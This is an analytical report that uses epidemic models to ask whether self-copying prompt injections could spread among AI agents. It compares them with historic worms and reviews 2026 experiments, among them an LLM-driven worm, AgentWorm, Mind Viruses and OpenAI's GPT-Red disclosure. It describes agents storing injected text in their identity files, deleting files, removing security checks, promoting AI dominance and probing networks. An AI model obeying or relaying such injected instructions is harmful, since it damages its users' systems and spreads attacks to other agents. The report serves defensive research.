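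This works when machines have similar numbers of links. In many real networks, most machines have few links and a handful have very many. A highly connected machine is more likely to catch the infection, because it has more infected neighbours, and it then passes it to more machines. Its effect on spread therefore grows with the square of its number of links. Averaged over the network, this gives a threshold of ⟨*k*⟩/⟨*k*²⟩, where ⟨*k*⟩ is the average number of links per machine and ⟨*k*²⟩ is the average of the squared numbers. The threshold falls as links become more unequally distributed.

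Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied the extreme case in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*. In a scale-free network, the number of links per point varies so much that ⟨*k*²⟩ keeps rising as the network grows, which pushes the threshold towards zero. Even an infection that spreads very weakly can persist if the network is large enough. Their simulations on networks of up to 8.5 million points matched this prediction.

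An infection that persists can still be rare, though. The simulated networks had an average of six links per machine, so the threshold in the 1991 model would be λ = 0.17. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's formula for these networks, 2e^(−1/(3λ)), predicts that an infection with λ = 0.05 would survive on about 0.25% of machines. With λ = 0.02, it predicts about one machine in nine million. That is less than one machine in their largest network, so in practice the infection would die out.

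This could explain why real viruses stayed rare but took so long to disappear. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani examined records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000 and found that some kinds typically lasted 14 months and others six to nine months, although antivirus companies usually had a remedy within days or weeks. Their explanation is plausible, but another is that many people were slow to install the remedy.

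Whether there is no threshold also depends on how unequally the links are distributed. In a scale-free network, the share of points with *k* links falls roughly as 1/*k* raised to some power. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* extends the no-threshold result to powers between 2 and 3, but finds that epidemics behave as they do on ordinary networks when the power is above 4.

Chakrabarti and colleagues object that two networks with the same numbers of links may have different thresholds if the links are arranged differently. They derive a more general rule from the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each linked pair of machines and a 0 for every other pair. The threshold is 1 divided by the table's largest eigenvalue, which reflects how quickly the number of possible routes grows with each extra hop.

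The three rules can give very different thresholds. If 100 machines are each linked only to one central server, the average number of links is about two, so the 1991 rule gives a threshold of 0.5. The rule based on squared links gives 0.02. The largest eigenvalue is 10, so the general rule gives 0.1. Under both later rules, the server makes an outbreak much easier, but the squared-links rule overstates this effect because the server's neighbours have no other machines to infect.

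### Worms that spread when people open something

A web page can compromise an agent only if the agent opens it, so the closest precedents are worms that spread when people opened an email or a web page. Their contact rate depended on how often people read emails or pages, and their conversion probability depended on what happened when someone opened an infected one.

If an email worm sends itself once to everyone in a victim's address book, R0 is roughly the number of addresses multiplied by the chance that a recipient opens the message and catches the worm. In one email system with 16,881 users, the 4,581 who kept address books averaged about twelve entries each. At twelve addresses per victim, the worm would spread if more than one recipient in twelve caught it. A few very long address books would lower that threshold, and recipients with no address book would raise it.

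A worm can succeed even if most people ignore it. Mydoom, an email worm first seen in January 2004, looked like spam to most of its early recipients, yet it infected at least half a million computers. Yamanner, which attacked Yahoo Mail in June 2006, required even less user action, since opening the message was enough to send copies to the reader's Yahoo contacts.

Some worms combined several routes. Nimda, released in September 2001, attacked web servers directly, sent itself by email and added code to infected servers' web pages to attack visitors. Email helped it get past firewalls that blocked direct attacks. Staniford and colleagues show that attacks on one laboratory rose from almost none to nearly 100 per second in half an hour.

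The Samy worm spread entirely through web pages. Samy Kamkar released it on MySpace, then one of the most visited social networks, just after midnight on 4 October 2005. Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity* explains that the worm copied itself into the profile of each user who viewed an infected one. It also sent Kamkar a friend request from every victim, which gave him a running count of infections.

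Kamkar had about 200 friend requests after eight hours. According to his own record of the rest of the day, which Aboukhadijeh quotes, he had 2,503 friends and 6,373 more requests by 1:30 pm, and 917,084 requests by 6:20 pm. The total passed a million a few minutes later.

These figures imply that the number of victims doubled about once an hour overnight and every 43 minutes in the afternoon. The worm probably sped up because more people were using MySpace during the day. A doubling time of 43 minutes means each infected profile infected about one new user per hour. Samy still spread about half as fast as Code Red, even though it had to wait for people to look at a page and Code Red attacked servers automatically.

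According to Kamkar, users who deleted the worm from their profiles caught it again as soon as they viewed another infected page. They were like the machines in the recovery equation that are cleaned but still vulnerable, and only MySpace could fix the flaw for everyone.

When one company controls the whole site, the size of an outbreak depends heavily on when the company acts. A similar worm hit Twitter in 2009, and Twitter counted around 200 affected accounts, according to Internet News' *Twitter Still Under Siege by Worm*, though new variants followed. Samy had also reached only about 200 users after eight hours, but ten hours later it had reached more than 900,000.

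The table gives the early growth rates of the worms for which good figures exist. The doubling times for Code Red and Slammer are ln 2/β. For Samy, the doubling time comes from Kamkar's counts, and β is ln 2 divided by that time.

| Worm | New victims per infected machine or profile | Doubling time | What limited the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 19 July 2001 | 1.8 per hour | 23 minutes | Waiting for targets to reply |
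| Code Red, 1 August 2001 | 0.7 per hour | 59 minutes | The same, with fewer vulnerable servers |
| Slammer, January 2003 | 7 per minute | 6 seconds | Bandwidth |
| Samy, afternoon of 4 October 2005 | About 1 per hour | 43 minutes | How often people viewed profiles |

### A worm driven by a language model

All these worms used methods that their creators had chosen in advance, so fixing a few flaws could stop them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) describes a test of a worm that instead uses a language model to examine each machine and work out how to break in. The researchers ran it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and smart devices. The model was small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and its weights were public, so no AI company could have cut off access to it.

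The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and started working copies of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven hops from the starting machine.

Only 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded. The others failed mostly because the model made mistakes in the code it wrote. But the copies kept trying, and a machine that had resisted one could still be taken over by another. The program also gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines whose flaws had become public only after the model's training ended, because it could look up published information about those flaws. Repairing one flaw would therefore do less to slow this kind of worm than it did to slow Code Red.

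Growth was roughly linear at first, then slowed as the easier targets ran out. The network was too small to show how the worm would spread on a larger one, since going from one infected machine to 20 takes just over four doublings. The results also don't give a value for R0, because every infected machine except the first has exactly one source. The average number of victims per machine in any finished outbreak is therefore just under one, however fast the worm spread.

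The conditions also favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one flaw it could exploit, there was no antivirus software or active firewall, and nobody cleaned infected machines, so γ was zero. All the copies shared a pool of graphics processors, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker starting with one. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts to set up its own model on a newly captured machine. Page (2026) reports in *You can't patch your way out of it* that not all experts see the result as a reason to panic.

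The Toronto experiment provides no evidence about how well injected instructions spread. Its language model was the attacker, and it broke into machines through software flaws and weak passwords. None of the victims was an agent that read a stranger's text and obeyed it, so the 44% success rate can't be used to estimate the conversion probability. Guan and colleagues also distinguish their program from self-copying prompts, which spread through AI applications without taking over the underlying computers. Such a prompt can spread without installing software, but only if one agent repeats it and another obeys the copy.

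## Can injected instructions copy themselves from agent to agent?

Injected instructions can copy themselves from agent to agent, at least in the laboratory. In experiments published in 2026, researchers planted the first copy, and some instructions then survived ten hops in a row while others never got past the first agent. The chance that one agent would infect the next ranged from zero to more than 90%, depending on the model, the route the text took and where the agents stored it.

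In all of these experiments, the researchers put the first copy of the instruction into an agent themselves. The results show how well an instruction spreads once an agent carries it, but not how often an agent would pick one up from a hostile page on the open web and start an outbreak.

### What copying requires

Suppose the shopping agent obeys the comment under the lentil soup recipe and adds the mustard to the basket. The agent is compromised, but the instruction hasn't spread yet. Four things have to happen for it to spread to a second agent. The first agent has to accept the comment as something to act on. It has to keep the text until it can pass it on, which may be seconds later in the same reply or weeks later in another session. It has to reproduce the text in something it writes, with enough intact to work again. Finally, another agent has to read the copy.

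The chance that the text gets through to the next agent is *a* × *k* × *c* × *d*, where the letters are the chances that these steps succeed, each given that the earlier ones did. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the overall chance is 41%. An experiment that stopped after the second step would give 64% for the same agents, so a study's result depends on which steps it measures.

A single step that usually fails can stop most copies. If agents that have kept the text reproduce it only 10% of the time, at most one in ten will pass it on, even if the next agent would readily obey it.

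Code Red, an ordinary computer worm, made exact copies of itself. An agent may shorten a text, reword it or mix it with other material, so the request for mustard could be lost after a few hops. But unlike Code Red, an agent can also answer questions about the text and try again after a refusal.

### The first demonstrations

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues built an email assistant that forwarded an injected text to the people in an address book. Three projects took the idea further in 2024. Researchers from Cornell Tech, the Technion in Israel and the software company Intuit built one of them, Morris II, named after the 1988 Morris worm. According to Security Intelligence, they tested it on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and an open model called LLaVA. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* explains that a model repeats the hostile text in its output, which the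 next AI system then receives as input.

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used an image instead of text to carry the attack, and simulated up to a million agents that chatted in pairs. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed injected text spreading between agents that were working together.

The software around the agents often did much of the copying in this early work. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that several of the early attacks relied on shared memory that stored incoming text and images unaltered, so agents didn't have to choose to save them. The paper also describes strings of characters that make a model repeat them as soon as it reads them. Such a string spreads well but leaves the agent unable to do anything else, such as promote a product.

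### How the 2026 experiments worked

Two studies in 2026 left more of these choices to the agents. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an unmodified version of OpenClaw with default settings on an isolated network. OpenClaw, the software for personal agents, had more than 40,000 active installations at the time. In each trial, an agent that already carried the injected text met a clean agent in a simulated chat channel.

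The text could travel as a link to a web page, as an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or in the chat message itself. It could make the new victim collect information about its computer, waste computing power, or fetch further orders from the attacker. Zhang and colleagues ran each of the nine combinations of route and harmful action 50 times on each of five models, for 2,250 trials.

A trial counted as a success only if the clean agent saved the text in its settings, carried out the harmful task after a restart, and included the text in its reply to an ordinary message in a new chat.

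Papadopoulos and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, studied what they call mind viruses, which are ideas or goals that spread because the agents that adopt them pass them on. In the first of two settings, six agents worked together on a software project, sharing files and sending each other private messages. The researchers told one agent to win the others over to a cause. The causes were the welfare of whales, the welfare of AI systems, the dominance of a particular country, and the dominance of AI over people.

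At the end, a language model read each agent's memory file and scored it from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, which meant that the agent had clearly argued for the cause in its own notes.

In the second setting, agents met in pairs, exchanged a few minutes' worth of messages and then lost all record of the conversation except what they had saved in files. Here an agent counted as infected if its files contained the text's content and would probably lead it to spread the text at its next meeting. Each newly infected agent then met clean ones, for up to ten hops. Some of the texts promoted a cause, as in the software team. Others called for an action, such as saving an advert for a cryptocurrency or deleting a user's files, and the researchers also checked whether the agent had carried it out.

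### How often agents passed the text on

In the AgentWorm trials, 63% of attempts met all three conditions. The rate varied from 40% to 84% between models.

| Model | Saved the text | Did the harmful task | Passed the text on | All three | All three at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% | 48% |
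| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% | 22% |
| Average | 77% | 69% | 73% | 63% | 46% |

The 73% figure for agents that passed the text on is a better measure of spread than the 63% figure, because it includes "asymptomatic carriers", which pass the text on without running the command in it. Kimi-K2.5, for example, often saved the text and then refused to run the command, but it still passed the text on in 55% of trials.

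The last column shows how much the attack gained from extra attempts. The infected agent could talk to its target for up to eight turns and could start again twice if the target didn't save the text. This raised the average from 46% to 63%. The gains ranged from eight percentage points against GLM-5 to 24 against DeepSeek-V3.2.

The add-on was the most successful route overall, at 82%, compared with 55% for chat messages and 51% for web pages. The order wasn't the same for every model. Against Minimax-M2.5, chat messages succeeded 96% of the time and web pages only 66%, while GLM-5 resisted both chat messages and web pages 61% of the time but accepted 90% of the add-ons. The add-on route also had an advantage because the researchers installed the packages beforehand. In practice, an attacker would first have to get a package into the marketplace and keep it there.

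Zhang and colleagues repeated the add-on test on Hermes Agent, a competing program with a separate codebase. Its built-in scanner blocked all the original attacks, but versions adapted by the researchers worked in 57% of 60 trials on Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91% for the same model and route on OpenClaw. The weakness therefore isn't unique to OpenClaw, but the software around a model can make copying harder.

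A reply that contains the injected text may not infect the next agent. To test how far the infection would spread, Zhang and colleagues ran 90 chains, each limited to five hops. The chains averaged 4.8 hops with add-ons, 4.1 with web pages and 3.0 with chat messages. These averages probably overstate how well the attack spreads in general, because the study's default model, Minimax-M2.5, was the easiest of the five to infect, and Zhang and colleagues name no other model for the chains.

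### Where the text is kept

Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 further trials, and no agent removed the AgentWorm text from its settings.

But an agent can keep a text without passing it on, as the paired meetings in *Mind Viruses* showed. Each agent had an identity file, which its software showed to the model at the start of every session, and ordinary files, which the agent had to open. Among the agents infected with texts that called for an action, the 88% with the text in their identity file infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. The 12% with it only in ordinary files did so in 17%. The first agents, which the researchers had infected by hand, did so in 61%.

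Most of the gap between 55% and 17% came from how often the sender passed the text on. Agents with the text in ordinary files failed to do so in 68% of meetings, often because they overlooked or dismissed the instruction after waking up, compared with 23% for agents with it in the identity file. When the sender did pass it on, the receiving agent was infected about 71% of the time if the sender had the text in its identity file, and 55% of the time if the sender had it in an ordinary file.

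When the hostile text was stored in an ordinary file, the step most likely to fail was passing it on, so a count of agents that have stored the text can greatly overstate how many will spread it. The shopping agent might keep the note about mustard for months and never mention it to anyone. The experiment may also overstate how often the text would reach the more dangerous place, the instructions that an agent's software loads at the start of a session, because many real agents can't edit those instructions.

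The infection rate also fell, as it did with an ordinary file, when Papadopoulos and colleagues gave the agents coding tasks. This was mainly because infected agents found the half-finished project in their files, carried on with it and never mentioned the text. Idle agents and agents with a blank identity file were easier to infect. A strong personality gave little protection against texts that called for an action. One agent told to talk like a pirate installed the software it was offered, saved the text and promised to keep it.

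### Which models refuse

The models' resistance depended on what they were asked to spread. In the software team, the argument for AI dominance persuaded agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but failed completely with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The argument for AI welfare, which the researchers class as benign, spread to some extent on every model except DeepSeek V3.2, which failed to write it into its memory. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute this failure mainly to a lack of ability.

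GPT-5.4 had rejected AI dominance in the team, but it was less resistant to texts that called for an action. In the paired meetings, it was about as easy to infect as Haiku 4.5. Resistance to an extreme opinion is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse to forward an instruction that looks like routine maintenance. Haiku 4.5 spread all four action texts in the main test, including the one that deleted files. A fifth text, meant to steal secrets, never spread on Haiku but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

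Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the action texts outright. Even the agent the researchers had infected by hand deleted the text from its identity file and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its identity file was blank. Both models objected to the self-copying, whatever the text asked for. Such a model can stop a chain with harmless content that a model trained only to spot harmful requests might let through.

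These comparisons favour models other than Gemini 3 Flash and Haiku 4.5, because the researchers chose texts that worked well on those two. Such texts may do badly on another model that is no safer in general. Sonnet 4.6 is a partial exception, since the researchers also tried to find a harmless action text that would work on it and failed.

The AgentWorm trials included no model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so their 63% can't be applied to agents running on those companies' models. Neither study tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

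### What gets lost on the way

A text can keep spreading after it has lost its original point. In the paired meetings, Papadopoulos and colleagues asked infected agents questions to test whether they still supported the cause they had picked up. Support for some causes stayed almost intact for up to ten hops. Support for others faded within a few hops, but the infection rate didn't fall with it.

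One text began as a call for AI rights. Several hops later, agents were still greeting each new agent and recording that they had met it, but they had dropped the position on rights. Another text claimed that AI agents owed their existence to American technology and ended up as a note about depending on Linux. A third argued for AI dominance and turned into an offer to write monitoring scripts.

Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons for the drift. Agents often added the new text to their existing instructions instead of replacing them, so the cause got mixed up with OpenClaw's default advice to be helpful and resourceful. Agents also tended to make the message more acceptable when they retold it in their own words. Texts that they passed on word for word changed much less. Agents mostly passed on the texts that called for an action this way, and the infection rates of those texts stayed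 roughly constant after a small drop at the second hop.

Zhang and colleagues also found that content degraded as it was passed on, but in their chains this slowed the spread. In chat messages, orders softened into suggestions and details became vaguer. Each chat hop worked 74% of the time on average, compared with 86% for web pages and 96% for add-ons, where every new victim received the original from a fixed source. If these rates held for longer chains, all ten hops in a single line would succeed 5% of the time by chat message and 66% by add-on.

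The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments used different criteria. In the drift experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues counted an agent as infected if its files held anything it was likely to pass on, even if the original cause had disappeared. In the AgentWorm trials, the text had to survive well enough to trigger a particular task. A garbled copy could therefore count as a success in the drift experiment but not in the AgentWorm trials.

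The stricter rule is more useful for estimating damage, because an agent that recommends mustard to other agents but has lost the instructions for ordering it does its owner no harm. The looser rule may be better for predicting spread, because a harmless copy can still travel and change again. In longer runs, Papadopoulos and colleagues found some evidence that the surviving changes were those that helped the text spread. They expect content to drift more in a mixed population of agents than in their tests, where the agents in each chain were much alike.

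### Bottlenecks and competing messages

Copying worked less well in less convenient settings. In the standard version of the software team, the first infected agent could message the other five directly and did much of the spreading itself. The result is therefore weaker evidence of self-copying than it seems, because one agent that keeps sending messages can win over five others even if none of them passes the idea on. Some agents did pass it on, though, including in one team running on Haiku 4.5, where agents that had started out clean sent each other specifications for analysing whale calls. They also planned to contact researchers but couldn't because they had no email.

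Papadopoulos and colleagues then allowed the first agent to contact only one other, which could contact the rest. Few agents adopted the cause, because the texts usually failed at the second hop. The researchers had selected the texts in teams where every agent could contact every other, so the texts had never needed to travel more than one hop.

Infected teams also did less harm than their talk suggested. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash often talked about converting or "purging" agents that hadn't joined the cause of AI dominance, and some changed files so that the message would persist. An agent went as far as probing the network around it in only one of 20 trials.

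The hardest test was a local imitation of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. An infected agent could spread the injected text only by publishing a post, which other agents might read among unrelated posts. None of the texts the researchers produced for this setting spread successfully. Some infected the first reader, but the posts it then wrote were too diluted to infect other agents. Agents were also more suspicious of strangers' posts than of direct messages. The researchers achieved moderate spread only on Gemini 3 Flash, and only when a conventional malicious program did part of the copying.

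This failure is some of the best evidence on how injected instructions would fare in public, because in the other tests the hostile text had the agent's nearly undivided attention. A comment about mustard normally sits among dozens of comments about salt and cooking times. Zhang and colleagues likewise expect infections to spread more slowly in real chat channels than in their own tests, because other messages would compete for the model's attention and people might notice an odd request. But the social network test covered only one simulated site and one way of producing texts, so a different approach might have worked better.

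### OpenAI's disclosure

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that GPT-Red, the company's internal attacking model, found text that made an agent do something harmful and copy the text into its output. OpenAI dates the finding to 27 June. The copies appeared in emails, files, code comments and Slack messages.

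In one example, an agent answering an email quoted the whole message in its reply, including the injected instruction. In others, an agent deleted a folder of reports or removed a security check from a project, then copied the injected text into a file. The email and file tests used experimental models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack test used GPT-5.5.

The disclosure shows less than its title suggests. The tools were simulated, so no real emails were sent or folders deleted. The published examples show that an agent can accept a text and reproduce it where others could read it, but, as Cross also points out, they don't show a second agent receiving the copy and obeying it. In the email example, the agent copied the text straight into its reply, so it didn't need to keep the text between sessions.

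The attacker also had resources few others could match. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a finished product. Still, the software was a leading developer's own, and the attack worked on at least one full-sized model. OpenAI said it published the finding because the type of attack was new. It has since made self-copying an explicit goal in GPT-Red's training so that later models can learn to resist it.

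### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The 63% from the AgentWorm trials is only coincidentally close to the 61% that Papadopoulos and colleagues measured for agents they had infected by hand. The AgentWorm figure comes from five models that had to meet three conditions, with up to three attempts each. Counting only first attempts lowers it to 46%. The Papadopoulos figure comes from one short meeting per attempt, using texts selected for their success against two other models.

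The definition of infection matters just as much within a single study. Across the same 2,250 trials, the average infection rate is 77% if saving the text counts as infection, 73% if passing it on does, and 63% if the agent must also do the harmful task.

| Experiment | What counted as infection | Help the attack received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat channel, Zhang and colleagues | Agent saved the text, did the harmful task and passed the text on | First copy planted, add-ons already installed, up to three attempts | 63% |
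| Software team, Papadopoulos and colleagues | Agent's notes clearly argued for the cause | First copy planted in an agent whose only job was to spread it | From none to most agents, depending on model and cause |
| Paired meetings, Papadopoulos and colleagues | Agent's files held the content and would probably lead it to spread the text | First copy planted, texts selected on two models, agents with little else to do | 55% from the identity file, 17% from ordinary files |
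| Simulated tools, Cross | One agent reproduced the text in its output | Attacks by a model trained for the purpose | Examples only |

An average of these results would not describe any real population of agents, because it would mix models that nearly always obeyed with one that always refused, and harmful texts with harmless ones about whales. The experiments are better evidence about what changes the rate of copying. Copying worked best when the text came from a fixed source and the agent saw it at the start of every session, and worst when the agent was busy or found the text among other people's posts.

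All the rates also leave out the last of the four steps. Whenever a test included a second agent, the researchers had arranged for the two to meet, so the copy always had a potential recipient. A real agent may talk to hundreds of others in a day or to none. To project their results onto a whole population, Zhang and colleagues had to assume five contacts per cycle.

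## Would the copying grow into an epidemic?

Self-copying instructions could cause an epidemic if their reproduction number started above 1. Estimates of its starting value range from 1.3 to 32. The lower estimates come from simulations in which assistants exchanged documents, and the higher ones from a formula with an assumed contact rate. Nobody seems to have measured how often real agents reach one another, so these figures are better evidence of what an epidemic would need than of how likely one is.

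### An assumed contact rate

Zhang and colleagues projected how their AgentWorm attack would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, roughly the number then active. They used the success rates from their chat-channel trials and assumed that each infected agent contacts five others per "interaction cycle" and that people clean 5% of infected agents each cycle. The estimated R0 was 21 for Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant of the five models, and 32 for Minimax-M2.5, the least resistant. In both cases the infection levelled off with at least 95% of agents infected.

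Only the success rates come from experiments, but R0 also depends on how many agents each infected agent contacts and how quickly people clean infected agents. If each infected agent contacts *n* others per cycle, each contact succeeds with probability *p*, and people clean a share *g* of the infected agents per cycle, then early on, spreading multiplies the number of infected agents by 1 + *np* each cycle and cleaning multiplies it by 1 − *g*. Zhang and colleagues convert these to continuous rates, which gives R0 = ln(1 + *np*)/−ln(1 − *g*). With the average success rate of 63%, five contacts per cycle and 5% cleaning, R0 is about 28.

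The outbreak shrinks when (1 + *np*)(1 − *g*) is less than 1, which means *n* is below *g*/(*p*(1 − *g*)). At 63% success (*p*) and 5% cleaning (*g*), the limit is about 0.08 contacts per cycle, or one contact every 12 cycles. If people clean half of the infected agents each cycle, the limit rises to about 1.6 contacts. The table applies the same formula to other contact rates, also at 63% success.

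| Contacts per cycle | R0 with 5% cleaned | Share infected in the long run | R0 with 50% cleaned | Share infected in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 | 96% | 2.1 | 51% |
| 2 | 16 | 94% | 1.2 | 15% |
| 1 | 9.5 | 90% | 0.7 | None |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 81% | 0.4 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 16% | 0.09 | None |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | None | 0.04 | None |

Five contacts per cycle is 60 times the limit when people clean 5% of infected agents, but about three times when they clean half. Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent cleaning alone cannot prevent a population-wide outbreak. That is true at five contacts per cycle, but their own chart shows that cleaning half of the infected agents prevents an outbreak at one contact per cycle.

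The limit of 1.6 also depends on the formula allowing people to clean an agent in the same cycle it was infected. If every new victim had at least one full cycle to spread the text, the limit would be about 0.8. At 5% cleaning, the change makes almost no difference.

The paper uses the label R0 for a second quantity, *np*, the number of new infections per cycle, which ranges from 2.0 to 4.2. It states that any R0 above 1 guarantees a self-sustaining outbreak, but this isn't true of *np*. If people cleaned three quarters of infected agents per cycle, the number of infected agents would fall by a quarter each time, even with Kimi-K2.5's *np* of 2.0. If they cleaned only 5%, an *np* of 0.5 would be enough for growth, because infected agents would have many cycles in which to spread the text.

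The choice of success rate matters less. Using the 46% rate for first attempts raises the two limits to 0.11 and 2.2 contacts, and using the 73% rate for agents that passed the text on lowers them to 0.07 and 1.4.

The model measures time in cycles of no fixed length, so it can't show how fast an outbreak would spread in hours or days. For Minimax-M2.5, the projected outbreak takes seven or eight cycles to approach its final level. That would be a few minutes if agents in a busy channel completed a cycle every minute, and almost two months if personal assistants completed one a week. The model also assumes that an infected agent stays infected for about 20 cycles on average before being cleaned, which would be 20 minutes in the busy channel and more than four months for the personal assistants.

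The projection also assumes that any agent can reach any other. Many OpenClaw agents probably work for one person and rarely or never share a channel with a stranger's agent, so the outbreak could run out of new targets, as floppy-disk viruses did, long before it reached 95%.

### How many contacts are enough

Papadopoulos and colleagues give a rule that doesn't require counting cycles. If an infected agent infects each clean agent it meets with probability *p*, the text will tend to spread exponentially when infected agents meet more than 1/*p* others while still carrying it. At AgentWorm's 63%, an infected agent would have to meet more than 1.6 clean agents. This matches the limit of 0.08 contacts per cycle, since an agent that stays infected for about 20 cycles would meet 1.6 others.

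In the paired meetings in *Mind Viruses*, text in the identity file spread 55% of the time, so an infected agent would need about two meetings to infect another. Text in ordinary files spread 17% of the time, so it would need about six. The average across both kinds of agent was about 50%, or two meetings.

Two meetings is few for an agent that talks to others all day, but each meeting in the experiment put two agents together for ten or more turns, mostly with no other work to do. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that real agents might interact much less. They ran a fixed number of meetings at each hop, divided among the newest infected agents, instead of simulating an epidemic, because the number of infected agents would have grown too fast to follow. Their results therefore estimate *p* but not how many meetings an agent would have.

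Public posts can spread an infection even when *p* is small, if enough agents read them. If one reader in a thousand were infected, an infected agent's posts would need to reach more than a thousand clean readers to keep the outbreak going, which is possible on a large social network but not in an office. The failed test on the imitation of Moltbook doesn't show whether this would happen, because with no successes, the real probability could have been one in a thousand or one in a million.

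An attacker on a public network may not need self-copying text. As Papadopoulos and colleagues point out, any post there can reach any agent, so flooding the site with automated posts might be easier. Copying is more useful where outsiders can't contact most agents directly, for example in a company where only a few agents deal with the public and the ones with important permissions are several hops away. Copying also makes an infection harder to remove. If owners clean a few agents at a time, the rest can reinfect them, so the owners would have to reset most of the infected agents at once.

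### Assistants that exchange only documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes simulations in which the number of contacts comes from everyday work instead of being assumed. Each person has an assistant with a private memory, and the assistants can't send each other messages. They only read, write and edit files when their users ask them to.

Suppose the shopping agent has stored the stranger's request for mustard, and its user asks it to write a menu for a dinner party. The agent adds the request to the menu, and a guest's agent later reads the menu and stores the request too. The text has then made a hop between two agents that never communicated and whose users only shared a file.

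The researchers built 36 groups of 3 to 12 people. Half were in workplaces such as customer support and hospital administration, and half were in private settings such as planning a party. A schedule of 10 to 20 time steps determined who read and wrote what. The researchers put the hostile text in only one file and ran each group twice with each of four models in OpenClaw. The text asked assistants to remember something and pass it on. The content ranged from a preference for Coca-Cola to an instruction to run the attacker's software repeatedly.

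In the main count, an assistant was infected if its memory held this content. The table adds results from a second set of simulations with 30 agents. Early R covers only the agents that picked up the text in the first 15 time steps.

| Model | Agents infected, small groups | Runs that reached a fourth hop | Conversion probability | Agents infected, groups of 30 | Early R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
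| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 69% | 60–80% | 1.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 76% | 77–97% | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 94% | 90–100% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 100% | 90–100% | 1.6 |

Many chains in the small groups stopped only because the simulation ended. Of the 69 DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs in one analysis, 65 ended before the researchers could tell whether the text had stopped spreading. After correcting for this, they estimated that 85% of that model's chains would still be spreading at the seventh hop. Chains on GPT-5.6 Luna often stopped before the simulation ended, with about 29% of the remaining chains ending at each hop.

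A clean assistant usually caught the text once it read an infected file, so the spread was limited by how often assistants read one. Depending on the model, 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants read carried the text. For agents caught up in an outbreak, the encounter rate can be more than 20,000 times the eight pages in a million that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web. Even at the lowest encounter rate and lowest conversion probability in the study, an assistant would catch the text after about eight reads on average. In an outbreak, the estimate of 1,250 days for an agent that reads 1,000 web pages a day would not apply, because the danger would come from its user's own contacts.

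Copying failed most often when an infected assistant wrote a new file. The text almost never disappeared from memory, but it appeared in only 69% of these files. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro included it in 83 to 86% of their files, and the other two models included it about half as often. By the 1/*p* rule, a new file by an infected GPT-5.6 Luna assistant would infect one clean assistant on average if roughly three or four read it. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the number would be slightly more than one.

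### Slow growth and a few big spreaders

The study's simulations with 30 people come closest to an epidemic. The researchers built three such groups, each with up to 60 time steps and about 190 tasks, and ran each group once with every model. Each of the 12 runs began with three infected files, held by three different assistants.

An early R between 1.3 and 2.1 is above the epidemic threshold of 1, but much closer to it than AgentWorm's projected values are. Preventing about a quarter of transmissions would bring R down to 1 for GPT-5.6 Luna, and preventing just over half would do the same for Kimi-K2.6. Under AgentWorm's assumptions, with an R0 of 28, reaching 1 would require preventing 96% of transmissions.

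The early values are rough because each is based on only 19 to 30 infected agents. Kimi-K2.6 has the highest R mainly because one of its agents infected 19 others. Without that agent, its R would be about 1.4, close to the values for the other models.

Despite an R above 1, the number of infected agents grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps. The researchers attribute this to the limited number of file exchanges and the shrinking pool of clean agents. Among agents infected between steps 16 and 30, R had fallen to between 0.4 and 0.9. A group of 30 is also too small to show much exponential growth. With an average early R of 1.66 and typically ten steps between an agent's infection and the infections it causes, the total would double about every 14 steps. Starting from three infected agents, it can double only a little more than three times before all 30 have the text. In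 a company with thousands of assistants, the total could double many more times if employees shared files as widely.

The number of others each agent infected also varied widely around the average. Of the 318 infected agents in the 12 runs, 53% infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Some agents infected nobody because they caught the text too late, but 43% of the agents infected by step 30, with about 20 steps left, also infected nobody. GPT-5.6 Luna's agents varied less, and none infected more than three others.

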